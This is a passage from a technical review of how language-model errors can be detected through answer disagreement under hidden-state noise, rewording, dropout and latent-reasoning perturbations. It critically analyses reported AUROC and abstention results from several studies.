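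The monitor samples ten answers to each question and computes their entropy. A question counts as an error if the most common answer is wrong.

To isolate the effect of the noise, Liu and colleagues first set the temperature to zero, so that the ten runs differed only in their noise vectors. On GSM8K, answer entropy tended to be higher on errors. They present this result as overlapping histograms rather than an AUROC, so it's hard to say how well noise alone detects errors. Still, the result shows that noise in the hidden states can produce informative disagreement without a token sampler.

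They then removed the noise, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and compared each question's entropy under the two methods. They interpret the correlation of 0.58 as a sign that noise and temperature capture complementary kinds of uncertainty.

Some of the mismatch must come from the small samples. Entropy estimated from ten answers is imprecise, so even two batches from the same sampler would not correlate perfectly. If repeated batches correlated at 0.8 for each method, the observed correlation of 0.58 would imply a correlation of about $0.58/0.8 \approx 0.73$ between the underlying entropies. Comparing two batches from the same sampler would show how much of the mismatch comes from a difference between the methods.

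### Noise combined with token sampling

The main experiment compared sampling with and without noise at a temperature of 0.5, using six models and three benchmarks: GSM8K, multiple-choice commonsense questions (CSQA) and TriviaQA. Each cell gives the AUROC without noise, then with it.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
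| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.53 → 82.70 | 70.72 → 72.83 | 77.40 → 78.49 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.85 → 78.50 | 76.52 → 79.55 | 75.86 → 77.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

Noise raised the score in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA gained less because its answers are short and direct, whereas the effect of noise accumulates as a model writes out its reasoning. They attribute Phi-3's tiny gain on TriviaQA to an already high baseline, which is possible, but nothing shows that a score of 82 leaves little room for improvement.

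The published confidence intervals are mostly half a point or less either way, but they only cover the choice of ten answers from a pool of forty, not the choice of questions. On GSM8K, where Llama-2-7B got about a quarter of the questions right, the choice of questions adds a standard error of roughly 1.4 points to each of its AUROCs. The error in the difference between conditions should be smaller because both use the same questions, but a gain of one or two points on CSQA, with its 1,221 questions, is still weak evidence by itself. The consistent direction across models is more convincing.

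The noise did not reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's majority vote was right 23.64% of the time without noise and 24.09% with it, a difference of about six questions.

Adding noise at a fixed temperature makes the outputs more random, so a higher temperature might have done just as well. Liu and colleagues checked this on GSM8K with a grid of temperatures and noise scales. Without noise, the AUROC levelled off between temperatures of 0.8 and 1, but adding noise at 0.8 raised it further. The best noise scale depended on the temperature, and moderate noise helped at every temperature tested. This is good evidence that noise improves error detection in a way that more random token sampling doesn't.

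### Choosing the scale, the layers and the score

The size of the gain depends on the noise scale, which Liu and colleagues tuned on validation data for each model and benchmark. The CSQA scores also come from that benchmark's validation set, so tuning and testing may have overlapped there.

With Llama-3.2-3B, a single noise setting for all three benchmarks, proportional to the size of the model's activations, raised the AUROC to 79.94 on GSM8K, 71.86 on CSQA and 78.35 on TriviaQA. The gains on GSM8K and CSQA were a little over half as large as with separate tuning, while most of the small gain on TriviaQA remained. An operator who doesn't know what kind of question will come next should expect results closer to these.

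The direction of the effect depends less on the settings. On CSQA with the same model, the AUROC rose steadily from 71.14 at a noise scale of 0.03 to 72.83 at 0.09, always above the 70.72 without noise. Bounded Gaussian noise gave nearly the same scores, and noise centred on zero gave 72.27.

The location of the noise made little difference either. In another CSQA test, the AUROC was 67.55 without noise, 70.03 with noise in the lower layers, 69.68 in the middle layers, 69.10 in the upper layers and 70.68 in all layers. Liu and colleagues add noise to the upper layers by default, but this gave the smallest gain. They used weaker noise outside the upper layers because small changes in earlier layers grow as they pass through the network. They attribute these results to Llama-2-7B, but the baseline and upper-layer scores match those of the 13-billion-parameter model in their main results.

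Noise also improved other measures of disagreement. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, the error-detection score for semantic entropy rose from 75.70 to 77.21, and the score for a measure of word overlap between answers rose from 77.40 to 78.90. Predictive entropy, which uses the model's token probabilities, rose from 79.28 to 79.92. Its score without noise was already higher than those of the four other measures with noise, so on short factual answers the choice of measure mattered more than the noise.

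### Rewording the question

An older approach perturbs the question instead of the network. In one example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 had to say whether the rapper Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so repeated sampling would nearly always give the same answer. But across four rewordings of the question, GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, each time with a likelihood of at least 83%. Half of these answers matched the original answer, so SPUQ assigned the original a confidence of 0.50.

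SPUQ can also raise the temperature, add meaningless tokens or change the system message. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, it roughly halved the expected calibration error on average compared with earlier methods. Gao and colleagues chose its settings using 30 labelled questions at a time. Raising the temperature alone also reduced the error, so rewording doesn't account for all the improvement.

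Lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean better error detection. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, giving a calibration error of 0.35. If a perturbation lowers every score to 0.60, the error falls to zero, but the scores still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gao and colleagues also found that SPUQ's confidence correlated better with accuracy in most cases, which is more relevant to a monitor.

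A later benchmark, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), found a modest advantage for SPUQ over count-only semantic entropy. Across four newer models and three datasets, SPUQ's average AUROC was 77.58, compared with 76.09 for semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between an answer and other samples without rewording the question, scored 78.28. Averaged over the four models, SPUQ beat semantic entropy by 3.6 points on TriviaQA but scored half a point lower on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. SPUQ also compares answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of grouping them by meaning, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

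Liu and colleagues compared a different input change with hidden-state noise by shuffling the worked examples in the prompt:

| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling only | 76.53 | 70.72 | 77.40 |
| With shuffled examples | 76.10 | 72.07 | 78.33 |
| With hidden-state noise | 82.70 | 72.83 | 78.49 |
| With both | 82.84 | 72.98 | 79.20 |

On TriviaQA, shuffling the examples helped almost as much as noise did. Hidden-state noise had a clear advantage only on GSM8K.

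### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Noise can also show where a written solution becomes unreliable. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to all token embeddings of a question and its finished response. They repeat this 20 times with a standard deviation of 0.001 and measure how much each token's log-probability varies. The model doesn't have to generate any new text.

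In one example, players on a football team swap positions. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, but the model writes that Claire is now the left midfielder. Under one perturbation, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, while that of the correct word, "right", rose from 0.222 to 0.295. The model gave a much lower probability, 0.252, to the "At" that opens a later sentence, but only because "After" and "Now" would also have worked. Noise changed that probability by just 0.004. Sensitivity to noise therefore distinguished a doubtful inference from a free choice of wording, which token probability alone would not have done.

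Wen and colleagues tested the method on responses that contained a reasoning error. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each, and human checkers agreed with it about 94% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the first wrong step was among the most sensitive 10% of steps in 40% of the responses. Ranking steps by token entropy found it in 20%, and sampling several responses to check which statements recur found it in 21%. Choosing the noise direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response raised the method's figure from 40% to 45%.

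The same noise was much less effective at detecting factual errors. On biographies of celebrities, random noise detected false claims with an AUROC of 57.6 to 67.5, depending on the model, compared with 77.8 to 88.7 for repeated sampling. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts depend only weakly on the preceding text, so disturbing that text doesn't expose them. The result fits the small gains that Liu and colleagues found on TriviaQA, although they added noise to hidden layers rather than to the input.

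A consistency monitor also has to compare scores across questions. Wen and colleagues designed their scores to rank steps within a single response, and they warn that scores from different questions may not be comparable.

### Monte Carlo dropout in language models

There is less evidence that dropout detects errors in language models, because many studies measure whether it changes the outputs without checking which outputs were wrong. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 small transformers on true-or-false questions and ran each of 200 test items 100 times. Ten of the 19 models were less accurate at a dropout rate of 0.1 than without dropout.

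The worst case was a version of RoBERTa specialised for question answering, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, the level of guessing. Its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, close to the 3.5 points expected from 200 coin flips. Disagreement between these runs would be very weak evidence of what the model could answer without noise.

Stability can also mislead. Caiado and Hahsler report perfectly stable predictions from some of their smallest models, but a model that always answered "true" would also be perfectly stable. At higher dropout rates, accuracy fell by 27 points on factual questions and by only one point on commonsense reasoning. But the reasoning scores had little room to fall, since four of the five best models already scored between 46% and 54% on that task at a dropout rate of 0.1.

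Other studies use dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty for each token. They average the predictions of the runs, compute the entropy of that average, and subtract the average entropy of the individual runs. The difference is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of model. If there are only two possible tokens, and two runs give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the entropy of the average prediction is 0.61 nats and the average entropy is 0.51, so the mutual information is 0.10. If both runs give that token a probability of 0.7, the entropy of the average prediction is still 0.61, but the mutual information is zero.

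*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) computes this quantity from 100 dropout runs and finds that it increases with the dropout rate. The paper treats this as the correct behaviour for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but raising the rate doesn't remove anything the model has learned.

*Distilling What Matters* (2026) checks that the mutual information scores are not all zero. With three runs at a dropout rate of 0.1, all 500 test sequences scored above zero in both models tested, but almost any noise that changes the probabilities would produce this result. The lowest score from OPT-2.7B (0.057) was higher than the average for GPT2-XL (0.049), so a threshold chosen for one model would not work for the other. The paper avoids this problem by using the scores only for relative comparisons.

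Dropout can fail on simpler problems too. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The Bayesian models' uncertainty grew in gaps between the training points and beyond them, but dropout's often did not. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example, where the spread did widen far from the data, is therefore not a reliable guide to how dropout generally behaves.

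### Epistemic uncertainty or sensitivity?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their AUROC gains that noise captures epistemic uncertainty. The gains show that questions whose answers change under noise are more often wrong, but this could have several causes. The model may not have learned the relevant method, or the solution may be long, which gives noise more chances to change a token and the model more chances to make a mistake. Either would raise AUROC, but only the first is clearly a lack of knowledge.

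In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide a more specific test by calculating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They add small random changes to the attention weights and compare the resulting token probabilities. The average entropy of the altered models is their aleatoric score, and the mutual information is their epistemic score. They sum each score over the tokens of an answer written by the unaltered model. If epistemic uncertainty made noise useful for detecting errors, the epistemic score should detect them better than the aleatoric score.

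| Model | MATH500, aleatoric / epistemic | GSM8K, aleatoric / epistemic | DeepScaleR, aleatoric / epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.61 / 79.74 | 75.03 / 71.79 | 83.52 / 82.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.43 / 82.86 | 80.97 / 78.31 | 85.31 / 84.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 82.55 / 78.96 | 78.81 / 70.75 | 77.52 / 73.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.74 / 81.87 | 80.70 / 74.95 | 76.39 / 73.55 |

The epistemic score had the higher AUROC in only one of these 12 combinations. The mathematics problems have definite answers, so there should be little true aleatoric uncertainty about the results, yet the aleatoric score predicted errors well. A high AUROC evidently doesn't show which kind of uncertainty a score measures. The epistemic score did slightly better than the aleatoric score on some logic puzzles, but mostly by less than the variation between repeated experiments.

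The result on factual biographies is harder to reconcile with the labels, because missing facts are a standard example of epistemic uncertainty, yet the epistemic score ranked the model's claims worse than chance. Overall, 52.4% of the claims were correct. Among the half that the aleatoric score rated most certain, 61.5% were correct, compared with 45.3% for the epistemic score.

Answer length may explain part of TokUR's success, because its scores are sums over tokens and tend to be higher for longer answers. An ordinary entropy baseline, which averages over tokens, had an AUROC of 57.08 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, compared with 80.61 for TokUR's aleatoric score. The weight noise is small, so much of that gap may come from summing instead of averaging. Problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues grouped problems by how often another model failed them,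 the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones within each group, although less well on most of the harder groups.

Researchers also disagree about which perturbations measure epistemic uncertainty and which measure aleatoric uncertainty. Gao and colleagues say that rewording a question measures epistemic uncertainty, because it tests how sensitive the model is. Liu and colleagues classify such rewording as aleatoric, because it changes the data and not the model. AUROC and calibration error can't resolve this disagreement, since the choice of label doesn't affect either metric.

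Training can also change a model's stability directly. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, fine-tune models with a penalty for differences between the predictions of two noisy runs. The penalty is zero whenever the runs agree, even if both are wrong. Other parts of the loss reward correct answers, but only on the 832 training prompts. On a new question, such a model might give a more stable answer that is still wrong, and the same noise would then reveal fewer of its errors.

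The evidence therefore better supports the interpretation that disagreement under noise measures sensitivity, which often accompanies error in multi-step reasoning. This makes it useful for detecting likely errors, provided someone has checked the relationship on similar questions. To show that the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, researchers would need to vary what a model has learned. For example, they could train copies of one model on different amounts of data about a topic and test whether disagreement falls as the data increase, while staying high on questions that are ambiguous for any reader.

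### Applying these methods to latent reasoners

The greedy-decoding experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest match to a latent reasoner with added noise, since all of its variation comes from the hidden states. But a text model turns each perturbed state into a token before the next step, so its next input is still an ordinary token embedding. Coconut feeds the perturbed vector back into the network, where the disturbance can grow or fade without that correction. Coconut also reasons for only six steps, so its gains could be smaller if noise works better on GSM8K because the effect accumulates over a long written solution.

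The results from Ouali and colleagues support the same conclusion. CODI repeated about half of its errors in every noisy run, and answer entropy can't flag those errors. Liu and colleagues got their best results by combining noise with token sampling. The equivalent for CODI would be to add noise to the thoughts and sample at the answer stage at temperature 1, which might vary some of the wrong answers that noise alone leaves unchanged. No published study seems to report an AUROC for that combination in Coconut or CODI, or to compare it with answer-stage sampling alone.

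Using the same noise vector throughout a run would also be easy to try. You et al. draw new Gaussian noise at every latent step, and these draws could partly cancel, as they do across the layers of a text model. A fair comparison would match the total noise strength, not only the scale of each draw.

The method of Wen and colleagues suggests a way to avoid flipping answers altogether. A researcher could add very weak noise to the thoughts and measure how much the log-probability of the clean answer changes. With two possible answers, the standard deviation of that log-probability is approximately

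$$(1-p)\,s\,g,$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability, $s$ the noise scale and $g$ the sensitivity of the margin between the answers. Take the earlier steep and flat questions, which both had $p = 0.73$, with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. At $s = 0.01$, neither answer would ever flip in practice, so answer entropy would be zero for both. The log-probabilities would still vary by about 0.005 and 0.001, which is enough to rank the questions. Whether that ranking predicts errors in a latent reasoner is untested, and comparing different questions is exactly where Wen and colleagues advise caution.

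Rewording the problem doesn't require choosing a noise scale, because Coconut follows a different trajectory for each wording even with greedy decoding. But a small model fine-tuned on one style of word problem might fail on a paraphrase just because the wording is unfamiliar. A test would have to check that the paraphrases don't lower accuracy on problems the model normally solves.

Most of the latent reasoners tested solve arithmetic and logic problems, the tasks where noise worked best in text models. Latent reasoners that answer factual questions may need a different monitor, because hidden-state noise added little on TriviaQA and embedding noise was much worse than repeated sampling at detecting false biographical claims.

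## Abstention experiments with noisy latent trajectories

Jerge and Evans tested a system that can decline to answer, which the sampling studies on Coconut and CODI did not. Their method, NoisyCoconut, adds noise to several runs and gives an answer only if enough of them agree. Despite the name, it applies Coconut's feedback loop to ordinary language models that weren't trained to reason in vectors, rather than to a trained Coconut model.

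### Five paths from one question

The feedback loop runs for up to eight steps. In the general form of the method, each step adds Gaussian noise:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t + \eta_t), \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I), \qquad \sigma_t = \sigma_0\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\mu_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is a running average of the hidden state's length. The noise fades from step to step but is stronger when the state is unusually long. In the main experiments, noise is added only to the first hidden state, and the later steps carry its effect forward. The model then writes a solution in ordinary text, and the software compares the final answers from five such paths.

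The noise vector is 0.2 times as long as the hidden state. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so this noise turns the state by about 11 degrees. Scaling the noise to the state makes the setting easier to reuse across models, but it doesn't correct for differences in how sensitive the answers are to noise.

To choose the noise scale, Jerge and Evans measured accuracy with noise from 0 to 50 times the length of the hidden state. As noise increased, accuracy held fairly steady at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. An S-shaped curve fitted the results for every model with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. With noise at 0.2 times the length of the hidden state, accuracy was within 2–5% of its level without noise. The curve shows how much noise a model can absorb on average, but it doesn't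 show which questions fail first, which is what a monitor depends on.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B produced degenerate text at every noise level when its last hidden state was the next input, so the experiments used its first-layer state instead. It is perhaps more surprising that the loop worked unchanged on the other four models, since nothing in ordinary training prepares a model to take its own last-layer output as input.

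### Accuracy when all five paths agree

The tests used about 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, its variant GSM-Symbolic, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each cell below gives the accuracy of one greedy run on all questions, then the accuracy on questions where all five noisy paths agreed, with the answer rate in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
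| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% → 91.2% (57%) | 74.0% → 96.6% (48%) | 65.1% → 87.3% (51%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% → 93.6% (39%) | 65.7% → 92.1% (30%) | 53.7% → 85.6% (27%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 69.5% → 93.0% (52%) | 72.0% → 95.3% (42%) | 47.7% → 77.5% (26%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.5% → 95.1% (59%) | 76.0% → 96.5% (51%) | 36.8% → 39.1% (48%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% → 95.2% (39%) | 64.5% → 96.5% (38%) | 54.1% → 83.5% (36%) |

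On the two arithmetic benchmarks, agreement clearly identifies questions that the models tend to get right. Part of Qwen's 20-point gain on GSM8K comes from taking the most common of the five answers to each question, which gives 78.2% accuracy without any abstention. Declining questions at random would leave accuracy at about that level, so the other 13 points come from choosing which questions to decline.

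An operator can also set a lower threshold. If Qwen answers whenever at least three paths agree, it answers 88% of the GSM8K questions and gets 84.1% of those right. If at least four must agree, it answers 75% and gets 88.1% of those right.

Jerge and Evans summarise their results as a reduction in error rates from 40–70% to below 15%. The 40–70% range is the error rate on questions where few paths agreed, not the error rate before filtering. On GSM8K, Qwen's error rate was 29% in the greedy run and 8.8% on unanimous questions, which is still a large reduction. On MMLU, the error rate on unanimous questions was above 15% for three of the five models, at 16.5% for DeepSeek, 22.5% for Mixtral and 60.9% for gpt-oss-20B.

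The published counts are detailed enough to calculate an AUROC, using the number of paths that reached the winning answer as the confidence score. The AUROC is 0.77–0.87 on GSM8K and 0.76–0.86 on GSM-Symbolic, about as good as the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy on other tasks. On MMLU it is 0.68–0.74 for four of the models and 0.52, close to chance, for gpt-oss-20B.

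### Most of the voting gain appears without noise

With the noise switched off, five greedy paths would be identical, so voting over them would gain nothing. Jerge and Evans ran that condition with Qwen on GSM8K:

| Paths | Noise scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy baseline) | 0 | 71.0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 76.4% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 80.2% |

Five paths without noise gained 5.4 points over the baseline, so they must have differed for some other reason, probably token sampling. The article doesn't state how tokens are selected, but the code that Jerge and Evans released samples them by default, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

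Adding noise contributed the remaining 1.8 points of the 7.2-point gain, or about 16 to 18 questions. If the two conditions were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2 points. It should be smaller because both presumably used the same questions, but one comparison of this size is weak evidence that the noise helped.

The ablation also doesn't report how often the five noise-free paths were unanimous or how accurate they were when they agreed, which matter more for a monitor than voting accuracy. Without those figures, the 91.2% can't be credited to hidden-state noise, because ordinary token sampling might have picked out the same questions. The greedy baseline doesn't help because it produces only one answer per question, so there is no agreement to measure. Liu and colleagues compared sampling with and without noise in text models and found that noise usually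 improved error detection, but only by a few points.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) allows a rough comparison for one of the models. It describes five-sample voting, without hidden-state noise, on 1,037 multiple-choice LSAT questions. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation gave five identical answers to 35.3% of them, and voting raised its accuracy from 58.7% to 62.6%. In NoisyCoconut, a DeepSeek distillation of the same size was unanimous on 35.7% of MMLU questions, and voting raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 59.8%. The questions differ, so the near-identical rates of unanimity may be a coincidence, but the LSAT result shows that token sampling alone can produce this much disagreement.

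Two responses to a GSM8K problem about popcorn illustrate how hard it is to separate the effects of latent noise from those of token sampling. In the problem, 30 kernels pop in the first 20 seconds, 60 in the next 20 and 120 in the 20 after that. The rate then halves. One response, written in English, halved 60 instead of 120 and ended with the wrong total, 247. The other, written in Chinese except for its closing line, halved the right number and got the correct answer, 285. Jerge and Evans noticed this kind of language mixing at certain noise levels. But the two responses halved different numbers in their written solutions, where token sampling could also have caused the difference.

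These models do much of their visible reasoning in text after the latent steps end, so sampling can change their reasoning as well as their final answer. In Coconut and CODI, sampling can change only the few answer tokens, so the results don't show how well the same abstention rule would work on a trained latent reasoner. Ouali and colleagues found that about half of CODI's errors on GSM8K recurred in all 16 noisy runs. For Qwen in NoisyCoconut, 45 of the 196 wrong majority answers (23%) were unanimous. The models and the number of runs differ, but one would expect a smaller share of repeated errors if the written solutions also varied.

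A proper test would run the same model with noise alone, token sampling alone, both, and neither, and compare AUROC or accuracy at the same answer rate. For ordinary models, it would also need a version without the latent steps, because the ablation doesn't show that those steps improve anything.

### Missing questions and low baselines

The answer rates in the table above are higher than the ones in the article. Jerge and Evans give a range of 31.1% to 53.2% for unanimous answers on GSM8K, which comes from dividing by 1,000 questions. But the agreement categories add up to only 900 for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and to 800 for two others. Dividing by those totals instead gives 39% to 59% on GSM8K.

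In six of the combinations, the greedy baseline covers 1,000 questions and the agreement results cover only 900, so the two accuracies are measured on slightly different sets of questions. The shortfalls are multiples of 100, and the released code saves its progress every 100 questions by default, so a lost or unfinished batch is a plausible explanation. If the missing questions are typical of the rest, including them would barely change the accuracies.

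The ablation's 78.2% accuracy for five paths has the misleading label "≥3/5", which suggests that the system abstained when fewer than three paths agreed. But the same counts show that this figure is 704 correct answers out of all 900 questions. The accuracy with abstention is the 84.1% given earlier.

The low baselines are a more serious concern. In the token-sampling logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3-8B solved 77% of GSM8K problems with a single sample. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 63.4% in the NoisyCoconut baseline. On MMLU, gpt-oss-20B scored 36.8%, where random guessing would give 25%. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists 52.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. Prompts and scoring rules vary between studies, but a gap this large suggests that something in the test set-up made gpt-oss-20B score below its actual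 ability.

Such a fault could also make agreement look more informative than it is. If the software cuts off long solutions and takes the last number in each as the answer, five cut-off solutions would often end on different numbers, so the system would abstain and its accuracy would rise. It would then be detecting solutions that exceeded the token limit, which is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. The released code limits each response to 2,056 tokens by default, and the DeepSeek model was trained to write long solutions. On 31% of its GSM8K questions, no three paths agreed, compared with 12% for Qwen. The results never mark a response as having "no answer", so any unfinished solutions would have counted as ordinary wrong answers.

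This explanation is a guess, and real difficulty could produce the same pattern. Checking it would require the text of the responses. A smaller uncertainty is which Mixtral model was used. The set-up lists one with 8 billion parameters, but the name in the results is Mixtral-8x7B, which is a much larger model.

### Unanimous and wrong

On MMLU, all five paths of gpt-oss-20B agreed on 430 questions, and only 168 of those answers were right. Raising the threshold made almost no difference to its accuracy:

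| Paths that must agree | Answer rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 37.8% |
| At least 3 | 92% | 38.0% |
| At least 4 | 72% | 38.5% |
| All 5 | 48% | 39.1% |

An operator who required unanimity would decline more than half of the questions and gain 1.3 points. The same model had an AUROC of 0.80 on GSM8K, so agreement can be useful with this model and its first-layer feedback loop. The multiple-choice format may have contributed to the weaker result here, because five paths can all choose option B if the model is biased towards that letter, whereas five arithmetic solutions rarely reach the same wrong number by accident.

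Ordinary token sampling can fail in a similar way. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Abstaining when agreement was lower would have raised accuracy only from 48% to 52%.

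The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when it wrote out its reasoning. It reached 80% agreement in 59% of the results, and in those its majority answer was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from the options' positions. A similar check on gpt-oss-20B could show whether its paths agree on the content of an answer or only on its letter.

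### Distance to a central trajectory

A monitor could also compare the vectors directly instead of counting final answers. Zhang and colleagues do this with sampled text solutions. They take the hidden state at the last token of each solution, scale it to unit length, and find a central point by repeated averaging. Each round gives less weight to solutions far from the current centre. They then score each solution by its distance from the final centre and use that score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

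In one test, they sampled 1,000 solutions to a GSM8K problem. The 913 correct ones were 0.249 from the centre on average, and the 34 incorrect ones were 1.029 away. With so many correct solutions, the centre had to be near them, so the gap is not strong evidence that distance indicates correctness. Like a vote, the method favours whatever most of the samples have in common. Suppose two tight groups of solutions are one unit apart, and 90% of solutions belong to the correct group. Their average is then 0.1 from the correct group and 0.9 from the wrong one. If 90% of the solutions are wrong, the distances are reversed, and the wrong solutions look reliable.

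Direct comparisons support this reading. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, sampled up to 256 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and chose one by its position in an embedding space. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the solution nearest the centre was much more accurate, and choosing the one furthest from it was up to about 20 points less accurate. But their clustering method performed about as well as a majority vote when they embedded only the final answers, and worse when they embedded whole solutions. For numerical answers, then, using positions in the embedding space seems to add little to counting matching answers. It is more useful for code and summaries, where answers rarely match exactly.

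Neither study tests abstention, which requires comparing different questions. The rewards in *Silence the Judge* would not work for this because they are rescaled within each question, so the solution nearest the centre always gets 1 and the furthest gets 0, however widely the solutions are scattered. A monitor would have to use the original distances, and an experiment would have to check whether they are larger on questions the model gets wrong.

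There is also less reason to expect such clusters in Coconut. A text model's last hidden state comes after a complete written solution, so it can reflect the answer just given. Coconut's thoughts come before the answer, and Wang, Vu and colleagues found no significant geometric differences between its correct and incorrect thoughts.

Jerge and Evans define a measure of this kind for NoisyCoconut, the average distance between the latent trajectories of different paths, but they base abstention on votes alone. The raw distance would partly reflect the experimenter's choice of noise. Two independent noise vectors, each 0.2 times as long as the hidden state, are nearly perpendicular, so the two noisy states start about 0.28 times that length apart on every question. Only how much the distance grows or shrinks over the following steps could carry information about the question.

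## Does the noise disturb the reasoning at all? Perturbation and causal studies

Monitoring a model by perturbing its continuous thoughts relies on the assumption that those thoughts help produce the answer. If the answer comes mostly from the question instead, noise in the thoughts will barely change it, and the runs will agree regardless of how well the model reasoned. Several groups have tested this assumption by corrupting, replacing or removing the thoughts.

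### Blending Coconut's thoughts with noise

Wang, Vu and colleagues mixed each of Coconut's thoughts $h_t$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, so that the model received

$$r\,\epsilon + (1-r)\,h_t.$$

At $r = 1$, nothing of the thought remains. They ran each GSM8K problem five times at each setting:

| Noise ratio $r$ | Pass@5 | Average accuracy of one run | Distinct answers among five |
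|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 31.0% | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 38.7% | 30.0% | 1.92 |
| 0.4 | 34.8% | 24.8% | 2.22 |
| 0.6 | 20.3% | 11.0% | 2.56 |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 7.4% | 2.62 |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 6.4% | 2.49 |

The answers vary even at $r = 0$, presumably because dropout was still on.

Replacing the thoughts entirely cut accuracy by about four fifths, so Coconut does use them for arithmetic. But the average number of distinct answers in five runs rose by only a third, to 2.49, whereas guessing numbers at random would have given nearly five. That average suggests splits such as 3–2, with an answer entropy of 0.67 nats, or 3–1–1, with 0.95. A 4–1 split, which is closer to the average without noise, has an entropy of 0.50. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore accept every 3–2 split, even though the latent reasoning had been destroyed.

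The remaining agreement probably comes from the question, which is still in the model's context when it writes its answer. The most common answer stayed the same on 54% of problems when the noise ratio rose from 0.8 to 1, compared with 45% when it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. So the model seems to produce default answers once the thoughts are gone. Most of those defaults are wrong, since on 87% of the problems none of the five runs gave the right answer.

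At the other end of the scale, a ratio of 0.2 left the most common answer unchanged on 76% of problems, which Wang, Vu and colleagues interpret as robustness. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the noise, because two batches of five dropout runs wouldn't always have the same most common answer even without it.

### The geometry of right and wrong thoughts

Wang, Vu and colleagues also looked for signs of error in the thoughts themselves. They sampled 3,014 trajectories and labelled each thought as correct if at least one of 20 continuations from it reached the right answer. Correct and incorrect thoughts had almost the same isotropy (0.0134 and 0.0130), a measure from 0 to 1 of how evenly vectors vary across dimensions. They also had nearly equal sparsity (0.21 and 0.22) and were thoroughly mixed in a two-dimensional plot.

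The paths from thought to thought were similar too. Correct trajectories were slightly more spread out around their centre (19.81 against 19.39), a difference of only 0.17 standard deviations. In a subset where a reward model judged every step correctly, the difference was 1.14 standard deviations. Wang, Vu and colleagues call both effects small, although the second is large by the usual conventions. Its p-value of 0.022 implies that the subset had perhaps twenty trajectories, and selecting runs that the reward model judged correctly would favour runs with visible differences.

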